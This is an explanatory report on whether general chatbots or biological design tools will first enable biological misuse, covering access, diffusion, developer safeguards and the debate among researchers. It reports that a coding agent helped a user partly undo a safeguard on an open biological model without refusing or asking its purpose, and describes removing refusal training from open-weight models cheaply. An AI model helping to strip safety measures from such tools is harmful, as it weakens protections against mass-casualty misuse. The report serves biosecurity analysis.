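# General chatbots and biological design tools: how accessible each is as a route to misuse

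## General chatbots, biological design tools, and what access means

Two kinds of artificial intelligence (AI) come up repeatedly in discussions of biological misuse, the deliberate use of organisms or toxins to cause harm. A general chatbot, such as ChatGPT, runs on a large language model (LLM), a program trained mainly on text. Anyone who can write a sentence can use one. A biological design tool (BDT) is an AI model trained on biological data, such as protein sequences, to predict or design proteins, genomes or other molecules. Specialists built most of these tools for other specialists. Chatbots cause concern because so many people already have one, and design tools because of what they might let a skilled person make. Which concern becomes serious first depends a good deal on who can get each system and what else they need to make use of it.

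### What each kind of system does

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers build a language model in stages. The developer first trains the model on billions or trillions of examples, many from the internet, adjusting its internal numbers, called weights. In further training, the developer rewards the answers that human raters prefer. Finally, the developer builds the model into a product. ChatGPT, for example, is a product that combines the GPT-5 model with a chat window, web access and software that processes what goes in and out.

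Users write to a general chatbot in ordinary language, and it replies mostly in ordinary language. Suppose a student stirs baker's yeast into warm sugar water, expects bubbles and sees none. She describes what she did, and the chatbot replies that the water may have been hot enough to kill the yeast, or the packet may have been stale. It suggests trying a fresh packet beside the old one. The answer contains nothing new to science, but it saves her an afternoon. *Risks of AIxBio* (2024), a white paper by staff of the US National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB), lists such troubleshooting among the benefits for well-meaning researchers, along with collecting scattered findings and making sense of technical language.

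AlphaFold, from Google DeepMind, is the best-known BDT and a harmless example. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein can do. Over sixty years, experimenters worked out the structures of more than 180,000 proteins, a tiny fraction of those that exist, according to *What are proteins?* from EMBL-EBI, the European institute that curates AlphaFold's predictions. DeepMind trained AlphaFold on such structures and on amino-acid sequences. The user enters a sequence, with one letter per amino acid, and gets back a predicted three-dimensional structure. According to Scientific American's *DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team. Here’s why scientists aren’t alarmed*, this gives researchers a starting point in minutes or hours that might otherwise have taken months or years, and they have used the predictions in work toward a malaria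 vaccine and hardier crops. AlphaFold cannot help the student with the yeast, and even in predicting structures it has limits, because many proteins switch among several shapes as they work and researchers still struggle to predict those.

Other BDTs work in the opposite direction. The user specifies what a molecule should do, such as bind to a certain site on a target protein, and the tool generates an amino-acid sequence that should do it. *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the field, describes a database of 1,196 AI models in biology from September 2024 onward. Nearly half are for protein engineering or for designing small molecules such as drugs. Universities produced the great majority of the models in the database. It also includes the leading language models, so not all 1,196 are BDTs.

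Sources use different terms for biological AI tools. "Biological design tools" is a loose name, since the class includes AlphaFold, which does not design anything. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* uses "biological tools". So does *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers. The brief treats "biological design tools", "biological AI models" and "biological foundation models" as names for parts of the same category. Bengio and colleagues count AlphaFold 3 as general-purpose AI because researchers can adapt it to many tasks, but it is general only within biology and users cannot converse with it. For questions of access, the useful distinction between chatbots and biological tools is what a person has to know to use them.

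AI agents are changing even that distinction. An agent is a language model set up to carry out many-step tasks by running code and using other software, which can include a BDT. The strongest agents run on frontier models, the most capable general models at a given time.

### Floor and ceiling

In 2023 the biosecurity researcher Jonas Sandbrink drew a distinction between language models and biological design tools (BDTs) that still organises the debate. He expected language models to lower the barriers to misuse for non-experts. By supplying and explaining dual-use science (science that serves harmful as well as good ends), they might remove some of the obstacles that earlier weapons efforts had run into. He thought this help would grow as language models turned into laboratory assistants that handle more than text, and into tools that do science with some independence. He expected BDTs to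 extend what sophisticated actors could do, perhaps as far as creating pandemic pathogens substantially worse than any seen so far, or weapons with more predictable and more targeted effects.

The usual shorthand is that chatbots raise the floor and BDTs raise the ceiling. Raising the floor lets less skilled people do harmful things that are already known. Raising the ceiling makes worse harm possible for people who are skilled already. (The Frontier Model Forum writes of "lowering barriers to entry" where others write of raising the floor; the meaning is the same, though the metaphor points the other way.)

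The danger Sandbrink saw in chatbots nearly requires wide access, because it comes from many more people being able to try to cause harm, a few of whom might want to. A chatbot with only two hundred users would hardly move the floor. The danger he saw in BDTs needs only a handful of able people to have the tool, and a BDT with two hundred expert users could raise the ceiling for all of them. He also thought the two could combine, with BDTs raising the ceiling and language models bringing it within reach of many more people. His proposed remedies included testing models before release, differentiated access to the tools, and universal screening of orders for synthetic genes.

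The NSCEB white paper of January 2024 sorted much the same thought into four boxes, by tool and by user:

- Amateur with a chatbot: false confidence, a novice who comes to believe that he knows all he needs to.
- Amateur with a BDT: no current concern, because the tool was probably out of reach for anyone without deep knowledge of biology and computing.
- Expert with a chatbot: again no current concern.
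- Expert with a BDT: nearly all the serious entries.

The commission's staff judged that language models did not significantly increase the risk at the time, because they offered little that a person could not find on the internet.

That judgement is now dated. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices. Each type of tool also no longer matches a single effect, since the Frontier Model Forum now attributes both effects to frontier models, which might help unskilled people operate specialised tools and might also help experts design and optimise. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a 2026 review by Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, suggests that people with basic university training in biology may benefit more from chatbots than complete novices, because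 they can ask precise questions and judge the answers.

The distinction between the two effects still holds. Sandbrink forecast that each class of tool would have one of them, partly because biological design tools were hard to use in 2023. If they stop being hard to use, they can raise the floor too.

### Five conditions of access

"Access" covers several things that people often conflate. In *Beyond Release*, Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) point out that a developer may release a generative AI system in full and most people may still be unable to use it. They distinguish release from the resources a user needs, the technical ease of use, and how well the system serves the user's purpose. For biology, Chan and colleagues argue that risk depends on more than what the AI can do. It also matters who is using it, how skilled they are and what they want, whether they can get into a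 laboratory and obtain supplies, and which safeguards apply. Together, the two accounts yield five conditions: the system is available, the user can afford it, the user has the skill to use it, safeguards permit the use, and someone can carry the result into the physical world.

Bengio and colleagues list seven degrees of availability, from models that a developer keeps entirely private, through models that outsiders can reach only through an application or a programming interface, to models whose weights, code and training data are all public. An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download, run and alter. It need not be open source, because the developer may withhold the training code and data. People can use a closed model only through its developer's service. BDTs fall along the whole scale. In Epoch AI's database, about 58% of models come with public code for running them,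 about 23% with public weights, and only 3.8% are available solely through a programming interface. The University of Washington released one prominent design tool as open-source software in December 2025, according to *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats.

Cost depends on whether a person uses a service or runs a private copy. Developers and hosting platforms offer most popular language models free for limited use. Running a private copy of a large model is expensive. Solaiman and colleagues calculated in early 2025 that Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, needed at least eight specialised chips costing about $200,000, not including the servers. Much smaller language models can run on a personal computer but are somewhat less capable. Most BDTs are also small, with tens of millions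 to a few billion parameters (the numbers a model learns, including its weights). In the compact format that Solaiman and colleagues assumed, each billion parameters takes up one gigabyte of memory. Llama therefore needs 405 gigabytes, while a BDT with three billion parameters would need about three, which a good laptop can hold.

Advanced biological tools take much more skill to use than chatbots. Anyone can put a question to a chatbot in plain words, though judging the answer may take some knowledge. According to the Frontier Model Forum, users of advanced biological tools often have to understand specialised concepts, choose the right tool, work from a command line, prepare inputs in the correct form, write scripts, interpret technical output and combine several tools. Good interfaces reduce these demands, but Solaiman and colleagues point out that they do so for everyone, including malicious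 people with little computer literacy.

The fourth condition, permission, shows the opposite pattern. A safeguard is any measure a developer takes to try to prevent harmful use. Epoch AI found documented safeguards on 95% of the frontier language models in its database and on 1.4% of the other models. It did not test how well the safeguards work, so the figures measure only how common documented safeguards are.

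The last condition is physical, because both systems produce only information, which can't infect anyone by itself. Chan and colleagues describe DNA synthesis, the making of DNA to order, as the bottleneck between a digital design and a real molecule; it once required specialised facilities, but commercial suppliers now offer it widely. A BDT can output a sequence that such a supplier could in principle build, which brings it closer to a physical product than a chatbot's advice. But AI-generated designs often fail to work as intended, as Bengio and colleagues note, so someone has to test them in a laboratory. Carrying out a chatbot's advice also requires someone with laboratory training.

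| Condition | General chatbot | Biological design tool | Easier to meet with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Available | Leading models: to anyone, as a service | Often as public code, less often with weights | Chatbot as a service; BDT as a private copy |
| Affordable | Free or cheap as a service; very costly to run a large model privately | Usually small enough for one ordinary machine | Chatbot as a service; BDT as a private copy |
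| Within the user's skill | Plain language | Biology and computing | Chatbot |
| Permitted by safeguards | Nearly all frontier models have some | Very few have any | BDT |
| Can be carried into the physical world | Advice that a person must carry out | A design that someone must make and test | Neither, clearly |

All five conditions have to hold at once, so the condition a system meets least well matters more than the one it meets best, and which condition that is depends on the person. Someone with no biology training gets an answer from a chatbot within seconds but can't get useful results from a BDT, even one that is free and has no safeguards. A BDT can be more accessible than a chatbot to a computational biologist, because she can use the command line, the tool seldom has safeguards, and the chatbot may refuse her request. Calling one class "more accessible" than the other is therefore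 not very informative without specifying for whom and on which condition.

The conditions also affect one another. Someone with money can hire people who have the skills they lack. A chatbot that explains how to install a BDT reduces the skill needed to use it, so access to chatbots can make BDTs more accessible.

### Three measures of spread

Diffusion is the spread of a capability from its first developer to a growing number of people who can use it. Writers on AI measure it in at least three ways: by counting users, by checking whether the weights can be downloaded, and by finding when an open model first performs as well as a closed one. These measures can give very different results for the same system.

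Counting users is the most direct way to measure access. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues reported that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week. The nearest equivalent for a BDT is Google DeepMind's count of over three million users of the AlphaFold database in more than 190 countries. But the database holds over 200 million predictions that AlphaFold has already made, and looking one up does not involve running the model. User counts also don't measure how much control a developer has over use. Every user of a closed chatbot reaches it through the developer, who can watch for misuse and close accounts.

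Developers lose control of a model when they make its weights downloadable. They cannot recall the weights, and Bengio and colleagues add that others can more easily remove the safeguards and that nobody can readily monitor what happens next. A single download is enough for this, so even a model with very few users may have spread irreversibly beyond the developer's control. Conversely, NTI reports that a growing number of companies offer biological design through web pages or programming interfaces, which gives customers the capability without releasing the weights. AlphaFold 3 falls between these cases. DeepMind published the code for running it and made the weights available for academic research, and independent groups have since built their own versions.

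Equal performance is what the open-weight lag captures. The lag is the time between a closed model reaching some level of capability and an open-weight model matching it. yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, gives a plain formula. Take an open model that came out on date *D* with a score of *S* on some index of ability, and let *T* be the earliest date on which any closed model had scored *S* or more. Then

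lag = *D* − *T*.

In June 2026, for example, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 scored 51 on an index compiled by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, matching a closed model from 3.4 months earlier. By then, the best closed model scored 60. A lag of a few months therefore means that people can download a model comparable to the best closed models of a few months ago, though it can still be well behind the current best.

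The size of the lag depends on what the index measures. On its own broad index, Epoch AI found an average lag of three months in October 2025 and, in May 2026, four months for the year so far. For cyber skills alone, the lag was six to seven months in October 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. A figure for general ability may therefore not hold for biology. Models with equal scores may also differ in usefulness. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compared public tests with private ones and found that the public tests understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. One possible reason is contamination, in which test questions appear in a model's training data and inflate its score.

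The third measure, the lag between closed models and the open ones that follow them, barely applies to BDTs, because a university group that publishes its best tool on the day it is finished leaves no lag to measure. Data on BDTs are also scarce. The essay *We need more empirical research on biological AI model safety* notes that a catalogue can show that a biological model exists, how large it is and whether its weights are available, but not necessarily what it can do. It adds that researchers have published little direct testing of the abilities that matter for security. RAND, which is building an observatory to follow these tools, says that no dedicated global observatory yet monitors how accessible they are becoming or how far they have spread. Estimates for BDTs therefore rest mostly on counts of what developers have put online, whereas estimates for chatbots can draw on a series of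 dated scores.

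## Four views on which route opens first

People who study which kind of AI will first help someone do serious harm hold four positions, and measurement alone has not settled the question. Some expect chatbots to matter first because so many people have access to them. Others think biological design tools (BDTs) deserve more concern. A third group thinks the comparison is becoming outdated because AI agents have begun to run BDTs themselves. Sceptics argue that nobody has shown either route to be open, and that the difficulty of laboratory work still stops nearly everyone.

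Writers disagree partly because a route can be open to a trained virologist but closed to a layperson. Those who put chatbots first are mostly thinking of laypeople, while those who worry about BDTs are mostly thinking of virologists. They also don't always worry about the same thing. The route that opens first may not lead to the worst harm, and either route could be the harder one for governments to control.

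### Chatbots first

The fullest early version of this argument is by Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023), in *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access*. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Much of what an attacker would need to know is already in print, but it is scattered across several fields and outsiders find it hard to follow.
2. A language model can tutor a person in all of those fields at once.
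3. Developers can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but once they publish its weights, anyone can undo that training at little cost.
4. Future models will know more and make fewer things up.
5. So if a developer publishes the weights of a capable enough model, a great many people will have an expert tutor that refuses nothing.

Gopal and colleagues accept the usual objection that all of this information is already on the internet, but say their argument doesn't depend on the model providing secret information. People routinely ask chatbots for things they could have looked up, because asking is quicker and the answers are easier to follow. A plan that looks feasible also attracts people whom a stack of journal articles would have put off. In Transformer's early 2026 article *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, Jasper Götting, a researcher at the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio,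 similarly contrasted getting everything in one answer with searching for the pieces and probably failing to find them.

To support the third premise, the 2023 team ran an experiment on what would happen once models had reliable safeguards. No such model existed, so they asked 17 participants to state openly malicious aims to two versions of the same open-weight model, Meta's own and one that other people had altered to comply. Meta's version nearly always refused these blunt requests, much as a well-guarded future model would refuse subtler ones. All but one of the participants found the altered version much more helpful. Nobody produced a complete, workable plan in the one to three hours allowed, though one person came close, and the model's false statements wasted a good deal of participants' time. The team estimated that training the original model would cost an individual $3 million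 to $6 million, whereas altering it had cost $200.

That difference in cost is the argument's best support. The experiment supports the second premise less well, because no participant worked with the internet alone. It could therefore measure the effect of the refusals but not uplift, which is how much better people do with the AI than with their other resources. The team's claim was also about later models, and they thought those of 2023 were arguably not yet dangerous.

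The claim that chatbots will become a route to misuse before BDTs do depends on chatbots having far more users. Suppose, for illustration, that one person in ten million would want to cause mass harm with a pathogen. A chatbot with 700 million weekly users would have about seventy such users, and a BDT with two hundred users would almost certainly have none. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reasons this way in an essay that Transformer quotes. He fears that there may be many malicious people of ordinary ability, and that if killing on a huge scale became easy, one of them would eventually do it. The argument also depends on most of these people being held back by a lack of knowledge, and on BDTs remaining too hard for them to use.

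Frontier developers have acted on similar reasoning since 2025, though they put it more cautiously. Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 protections* explains why, in May 2025, the company released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards without having determined that the model needed them. Anthropic later said it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with a basic scientific or technical background who tried to develop such weapons. In June 2025, OpenAI wrote in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* that it expected its coming models to reach the level it calls High, at which a model could give meaningful help to novices with basic relevant training. OpenAI admitted that its assessments rest on assumptions that are hard to test, but it thought it unacceptable to wait for an attack before deciding how much protection was enough. According to NTI's *Risky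 Business*, OpenAI classified ChatGPT Agent as High as a precaution.

This is an argument about how to act when the facts are uncertain. It assumes that a biological attack could be catastrophic, that no available test can show that a model is harmless, and that too much caution does far less harm than too little. Someone could accept these premises and still doubt that any novice has made much progress with a chatbot. A developer's decision to add safeguards is therefore weak evidence that the chatbot route is open.

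The developers' factual claims have grown stronger since then. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) states that the company's tests show Fable 5 could give a malicious user significant help that they could not find elsewhere. Anthropic had launched the model with almost every biology question blocked, accepting that this would frustrate legitimate users, and narrowed the block in August 2026. Its *System Card* (2026) for the next version, Fable 5.1, is more guarded. A model meets the company's threshold for known weapons, CB-1, if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a weapon capable of catastrophic damage. Anthropic writes that nobody can say with full confidence whether a model meets this threshold, and treats Fable 5.1 as meeting it as a precaution.

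A well-run trial could refute the view that the chatbot route opens first. Its premise about knowledge would be wrong if novices using the strongest models without safeguards did no better at harmless laboratory tasks than novices with only the internet. Anthropic accepted something like this in 2025, when it said it might remove Opus 4's new protections if it concluded that the model fell short of its threshold. Years without an attack would be much weaker evidence, because good safeguards would have the same result. Even if the premise about knowledge were right, the claim about order could still be wrong if skilled people were getting dangerous results from BDTs while novices with chatbots were still making no progress.

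### BDTs as the larger worry

*Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, Halstead's 2024 post for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, is the main statement of this view. He first considers how severe the harm could be. He writes that thousands of people can already make a virus from scratch without AI, so a chatbot that raises the floor enlarges an existing danger, whereas a BDT that raised the ceiling would create a new one. He thinks that most BDTs pose limited risk, and that the amount of risk the others could add is difficult to know.

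Halstead's argument is mostly about control. A handful of technology companies make the leading chatbots, so a government can meet with all of them at once. The leading BDTs come from many research groups in different countries, often with small budgets, and a voluntary rule works only if nearly all of them follow it. A group that dislikes a binding rule could move to another country. Most of these researchers also come from a tradition of publishing everything, so Halstead expects little from asking them to add safeguards, which others could remove.

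BDTs are also harder to test than chatbots. Developers test chatbots by red-teaming, or deliberately trying to get harmful output, mostly to check whether a non-expert can reach what experts already know. With a BDT, testers might have to find out whether the tool can design something dangerous that nobody has thought of. If it could, the test itself would create a hazard, and someone would have to make the design in a laboratory to confirm that it was dangerous. Halstead suggests that governments instead review the published literature for signs of dangerous abilities in tools already released.

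His best-known point is that oversight rules based on computing power have covered almost no BDTs. Regulators often decide which models need oversight by their training "compute", the number of arithmetic operations used to train them. This works fairly well for language models, because more compute has strongly predicted more ability. In October 2023 a US executive order required developers to report on models trained mainly on biological sequence data if training took more than 10²³ operations. Halstead writes in his main text that this might apply to only one existing model, but he counts three in his appendix. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" above 10²⁵ operations, a threshold a hundred times higher, which no BDT had reached. Transformer reports that President Trump has since rescinded the US order.

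Lowering the threshold would not answer Halstead's objection. BDTs vary far more than language models do in their training data and purpose. A small tool trained on the right data might do one dangerous thing very well, while a large one might do nothing of concern. A lower threshold would therefore cover many more tools without separating the risky from the harmless. *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026), a presentation by a researcher at RAND Europe, extends this reasoning to export controls on AI chips, which do little to restrain a developer who needs few chips. Zakaria also points out that most AI safety rules are designed for systems that converse and can refuse requests, and BDTs usually do neither.

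Zakaria was presenting an index that RAND Europe compiled with the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a British think tank, and that comes close to the literature review Halstead had asked for. The reviewers rated 57 of the most advanced tools, put nearly a quarter in their most serious category, and found that most of that quarter were open source. Transformer reports that the two organisations also found no correlation between a tool's potential for misuse and whether its makers released it openly. This supports Halstead's premise about openness better than a count of open tools would, because it suggests that researchers publish the worrying tools as readily as the harmless ones.

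Halstead concedes that novices are unlikely to use a BDT successfully. He argues that the route is already open to a small group of capable people, and that governments have few means of closing it. Most of the biosecurity experts whom Transformer interviewed also feared sophisticated actors more than novices. A good reply is that very few people with the skill to carry out an attack seem to want to, since the United States alone awards nearly 10,000 doctorates in the biological and biomedical sciences each year and attacks remain extremely rare.

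The point about compute is easy to test. A threshold would work if the risk ratings of the 57 tools rose steadily with the compute that went into them. The point about openness would weaken if universities adopted managed access, giving a tool only to users whose identity or purpose someone has checked. The argument about severity depends on whether BDT designs work when people make them. Sandbrink (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, raised the possibility that general language models could eventually become better at biological design than the specialised tools. That would undermine the whole position, because the most dangerous abilities would then belong to a few large companies, which compute thresholds do cover.

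### Agents and the end of the division

Sandbrink, who distinguished the two classes, expected language models to make BDTs accessible to more people. In April 2026, Righetti, Lukosiute and Black argued in *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* that this had begun and that it went further than he had foreseen.

They describe three ways an agent can make a BDT more accessible to a person. It can operate the tool by choosing the inputs, running the software and reading the results. It can alter the tool, including any built-in safeguards. It can also help build a new one. BDTs take much less effort to build than frontier models. Three graduate students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology took four months to build one that matched the accuracy of AlphaFold 3. Building a BDT is mostly machine-learning engineering, which AI companies are also training their agents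 to do.

The underlying argument is that most BDTs are already public, and a lack of skill in computing and biology keeps people from using them. Agents now have the computing skill and some of the biology, so a person with a good agent also has, in effect, a large collection of BDTs. The Frontier Model Forum made much the same argument in July 2026. It added that an agent need not advance biology, only reduce the expertise a person needs to use existing tools. It also warned that developers who test an agent and a tool separately may miss what the two can do together, and that agents might learn to approximate a restricted tool from the published papers about it. If they do, restricting access to the original would protect less than its developers hope.

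Righetti and colleagues offer a small demonstration. Lukosiute, who had no background in biology, used a commercial coding agent to partly undo a safeguard on an open-weight biological model. It took her a weekend, and the agent never refused or asked what the work was for. Righetti and colleagues acknowledge that one case can prove little. Lukosiute had worked as an AI engineer, so she was a novice only in biology. She could also draw on code that other researchers had published since a biologist first did similar work. The improvement was not statistically significant on data the altered model had not seen in training. Righetti and colleagues also judge the added danger to be low, because better models for the same tasks are already public. Still, the case shows that a safeguard that relied on coding being hard did not hold up well against a coding agent.

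General models have also begun to raise concerns that people once reserved for BDTs. Anthropic's second threshold, CB-2, covers new weapons. A model crosses it if a well-resourced team could use the model in place of the few world-leading specialists whose scarcity is now the main obstacle. In June 2026 Anthropic judged that its Mythos 5 model fell short of CB-2, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models. It thought that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. A year earlier it had worried mostly about people with a basic degree. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the company offers the latest model in that line to vetted organisations through its verification programmes.

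If agents do join the two routes, it makes less sense to ask which opens first. The joint route opens when its last missing part is available, and since many BDTs are already public, that part is either a capable enough agent or the laboratory work. This view is therefore close to the chatbots-first case on timing, because agents spread as chatbots do, and close to Halstead's view on how bad the harm could be. People who worry mainly about BDTs have also noticed that agents could join the routes. Halstead described such systems in 2024 and thought them immature. Zakaria now warns that a BDT's difficulty is no protection once someone connects it to a general model, and Richard Moulange of CLTR told Transformer that he expects biologists to work through agents routinely within a few years.

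Righetti and colleagues say that a shortage of data is the most likely reason their forecast would fail. They estimate that AlphaFold 2 cost about $1 million to train at 2021 prices and might cost as little as $50,000 on 2026 hardware. But it learned from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of protein structures that took decades of experiments and roughly $12 billion to fill. An agent can write the code for a new BDT in days, but it cannot do decades of experiments. If dangerous abilities depend on data that nobody has collected, better coding will add little risk. Righetti and colleagues suspect that data is a strong constraint, but they think it will limit progress only in some areas of biology, and that agents could gather public data now scattered through the appendices of papers.

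The view would also fail if people without training could not tell an agent's good output from its bad. Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5.1, in which experts tried to develop harmful scenarios with the model's help, provide some evidence of this. The model sounded too optimistic and sometimes presented guesses as figures. Users who knew enough to challenge it caught the errors, and the others carried them forward. In a defensive exercise from the same set of tests, by contrast, teams of biologists, each working with an expert in language models, planned how to protect a crop against an imaginary engineered disease, and the graders could not reliably tell the specialists' plans from the generalists'. But the generalists had doctorates in microbiology, so an agent may help generalist biologists match specialists long before it helps people who are not biologists match either.

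### Thin evidence and the laboratory bench

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) examines whether the theory behind each route is sound and whether anyone has tested it properly, and finds the published work lacking on both counts. It argues that an attack takes many steps, from an intention through a design to a physical agent and its release. AI has so far affected mainly the early steps, which consist of information. The later steps require materials, equipment, money and practical skill. The paper concludes that AI's contribution is a future risk and not an immediate threat until someone shows that help with the early steps makes the whole attack more likely to succeed.

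Suppose a hypothetical attack takes five steps, and an attacker has a one-in-ten chance of completing each. The chance of completing all five is one in 100,000. If AI made the first step certain, the chance would rise to one in 10,000. Both sides can cite this result, because the risk has grown tenfold but the attempt still nearly always fails. Which fact matters more depends on how many people try, so the reach of chatbots is relevant here too.

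On chatbots, Peppin and colleagues found four studies:

- An early exercise with roughly a dozen students reported that language models could help, but had no comparison group using only the internet.
- RAND assigned 45 people at random to teams with the internet alone or with a language model as well, and found no statistically significant difference between their plans.
- OpenAI tested 100 people, half of them with doctorates in biology, and again found no statistically significant effect.
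- Anthropic reported "minor uplift" for its Claude 3 model without giving the number of participants or saying whether the result was significant.

One contractor, Gryphon Scientific, took part in three of the four. None of the studies looked past information and planning to physical work.

These results justify less confidence than either side might like. A small trial can easily miss a moderate effect, so a non-significant result doesn't rule one out, and the review notes the limited samples. The studies also tested models from the period of GPT-4 and Claude 3, which are now far behind the frontier. The sceptics' complaint about method has held up better than their assessment of ability. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside review by MCNAIR, notes that most of Anthropic's judgement about new weapons still depends on exercises in which people work with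 the model and assess what it gives them. A trial of 153 novices doing real laboratory tasks, reported by Transformer in early 2026, found no significant benefit from language models.

Peppin and colleagues have different doubts about BDTs. AlphaFold's predicted structures have been less useful to drug designers than structures from experiments. Such tools learn patterns and contain almost no physics or chemistry, so they cannot account for conditions such as acidity or temperature. The data they need is expensive, and companies own much of it, so progress will probably be uneven. The researchers knew of no case of anyone using a BDT to cause real harm.

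They call it irresponsible to dismiss the danger. Like Halstead, they reject compute thresholds for BDTs as impractical and want scrutiny to concentrate on models made for biology rather than on every general-purpose model. But Halstead would start planning for new rules now, while they would first ask for a precise account of how the harm comes about.

Both camps cite the same estimate, that as many as 30,000 researchers may have the laboratory skills to build one kind of virus. Gopal and colleagues used it in 2023 as a sign that the barrier was already low, and Peppin and colleagues used it two years later to show how few people could do such work. Both trace it to Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and a co-author of the 2023 paper. Whether 30,000 seems like many people or very few depends on whether the fear is that one of them might be murderous or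 that anybody at all could do it.

The most direct challenge to the sceptics' position concerns tacit knowledge, the skill that people pick up by practice and seldom write down. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that safety assessments rely too heavily on it as a barrier, which gives false reassurance. One of their cases is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build an explosive. The case shows that a determined person can sometimes acquire such skill alone, though a single example from chemistry does not show that working with living material would be as easy. Sandbrink had earlier thought that AI would hardly affect manual skills such as pipetting, but could supply the small unwritten adjustments that make a published method work, because those can be put into words. OpenAI acknowledges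 that access to laboratories and materials remains a barrier, though not an absolute one.

The sceptics would be wrong, at least about the tasks tested, if a trial found that novices with AI completed physical laboratory work much more often than novices without it. A documented plot in which AI had supplied what the plotters lacked would also refute them. No public evidence yet shows either. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) lists biological misuse among seven kinds of activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The radio station WDBO reported that unnamed actors had tried to use the company's models for research that could have led to biological weapons. This suggests that some people are interested, but it does not show that they would have succeeded. Steph Batalis, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Transformer that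 fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks have ever taken place, which makes it very hard to say whether a lack of knowledge has kept the number down.

### The points on which they part

Much of the dispute comes down to five questions of fact:

- Speed of chatbot diffusion: how long is the open-weight lag for dangerous biological abilities? Gopal and colleagues need it to be short. So do those who expect agents to join the two routes, if companies manage to keep their own agents under control.
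- Speed of BDT diffusion: do new BDTs reach everyone on the day their makers finish them, and are they good enough for that to matter? Halstead and Zakaria stress how freely the tools spread. Peppin and colleagues stress how slowly and unevenly the tools improve. Both could be right.
- Usability: can someone without training get a sound result from a BDT by way of an agent, and recognise an unsound one? If so, the old division between the two classes is finished. If not, BDTs remain a matter for specialists.
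- Laboratory skill: how much of the physical work can AI teach, and how much still takes years at the bench? This question has the most power to change the others. If the bench stops novices whatever they have read, then both chatbots and BDTs matter mainly for people who already have training, and the argument from 700 million users loses most of its force.
- Strength of safeguards: do refusals, monitoring and managed access stop a determined person, or only delay one? Frontier developers are relying on them to keep the chatbot route closed. Halstead doubts that they can work on tools anyone can download, and Righetti and colleagues think that agents will wear them down further. Both GovAI posts, and Sandbrink before them, therefore place much of their hope in synthesis screening, the checks that DNA suppliers make on customers and orders, because it applies whichever kind of AI a person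 has used.

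## How fast chatbot capabilities reach everyone

Chatbots already have more than a billion users, and the cost of running one at a given level of ability is falling steeply. It is less clear how soon an ability that first appears in a closed model reaches one that anyone can download. Published estimates range from about three to ten months, and none is specific to biology.

### Users and prices

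ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users in 2023 and more than 800 million in October 2025, according to Tech.eu's *ChatGPT has more than 800 million weekly active users, says Altman* (2025). OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* gave a figure of 1.2 billion in September 2026. Google's Gemini app passed a billion monthly users in October 2026, up from 650 million a year earlier, according to PPC Land's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn, Alphabet says* (2026). Adding the OpenAI and Google figures would count many people twice and mix weekly users with monthly ones.

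About one person in seven now uses ChatGPT in a given week, so the number can't grow twelvefold again. The chatbots-first argument multiplies the number of users by the small share who might want to cause mass harm, so going from the 700 million users in the earlier illustration to 1.2 billion raises the result by about 70%. A model that became good enough to make a real difference to novices would affect all those users at once. From here on, the argument depends more on what chatbots can do than on how many people use them.

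Price hardly matters to someone who asks a free chatbot a few questions, but it matters more for long jobs, such as an agent working for hours on one task. Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) that the cost of reaching a given score on a benchmark, a standard test for AI models, falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a job that costs $100 today would cost about $8 in a year and 60 cents in two.

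Other estimates vary widely. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found that prices fell five- to tenfold a year. Epoch AI had earlier found yearly falls of ninefold to 900-fold, depending on the score and the test. Even at fivefold a year, the $100 job would cost $4 after two years.

All these estimates track the price of a fixed level of ability. The best models do not necessarily get cheaper, and Gundlach and colleagues note that much recent progress has come from using more expensive ones. A new ability may therefore be expensive at first, which slows its spread a little, but its price soon falls.

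### How Epoch AI computes the lag

Epoch AI measures the open-weight lag using the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into a single score. GPT-4, from March 2023, scores about 126, and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150.

In October 2025, Epoch AI measured how long the best open models took to match the best closed models' scores. The lag averaged 3.5 months, which Epoch AI reported as about three, with a 90% interval for the average of 1.1 to 5.3 months. The lag varied widely: DeepSeek-V2, an open model, took about 14 months to catch up with GPT-4, whereas Llama 3.1 405B matched the best closed model until OpenAI released o1-mini in September 2024.

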